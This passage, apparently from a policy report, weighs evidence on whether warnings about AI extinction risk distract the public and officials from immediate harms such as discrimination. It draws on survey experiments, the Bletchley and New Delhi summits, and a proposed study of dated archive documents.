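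One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. When they repeated the question with a larger American sample, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The drop in the second experiment was probably chance too.

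This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms, but it does not show what years of such coverage would do. People could also rate themselves as very worried about everything at once. When the American message test forced people to choose, existential risk came last, which suggests that it would not easily replace jobs or children as the top concern either.

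Officials have to choose between risks far more often than survey participants do. A participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring as serious. A congressional committee with time for ten hearings on AI has to drop one subject to add another, and a ministry with money for 20 specialists must decide what they will study. Distraction could therefore happen inside a government even if no voter became less concerned about anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle how it affects institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

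The Bletchley summit is the clearest example of extreme risks displacing others, because time that could have gone to discrimination and automation went to misuse and loss of control. By the New Delhi summit, the extreme risks were no longer prominent either. That summit's declaration emphasized economic growth, as the African strategies do, so the focus on growth may draw more of officials' attention away from other risks than concern about extinction does.

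Nobody appears to have directly tested whether warnings about extinction distracted officials from other AI risks, although the archive's dated documents make a test possible. A researcher could check whether the share of documents that mention discrimination fell after the extinction statement of May 2023, and whether it fell most in the committees that held hearings about extreme risks. The researcher would have to treat documents from 2025 onwards separately, because Donald Trump returned to office that January and cancelled Biden's main order on AI, which had dealt with discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.
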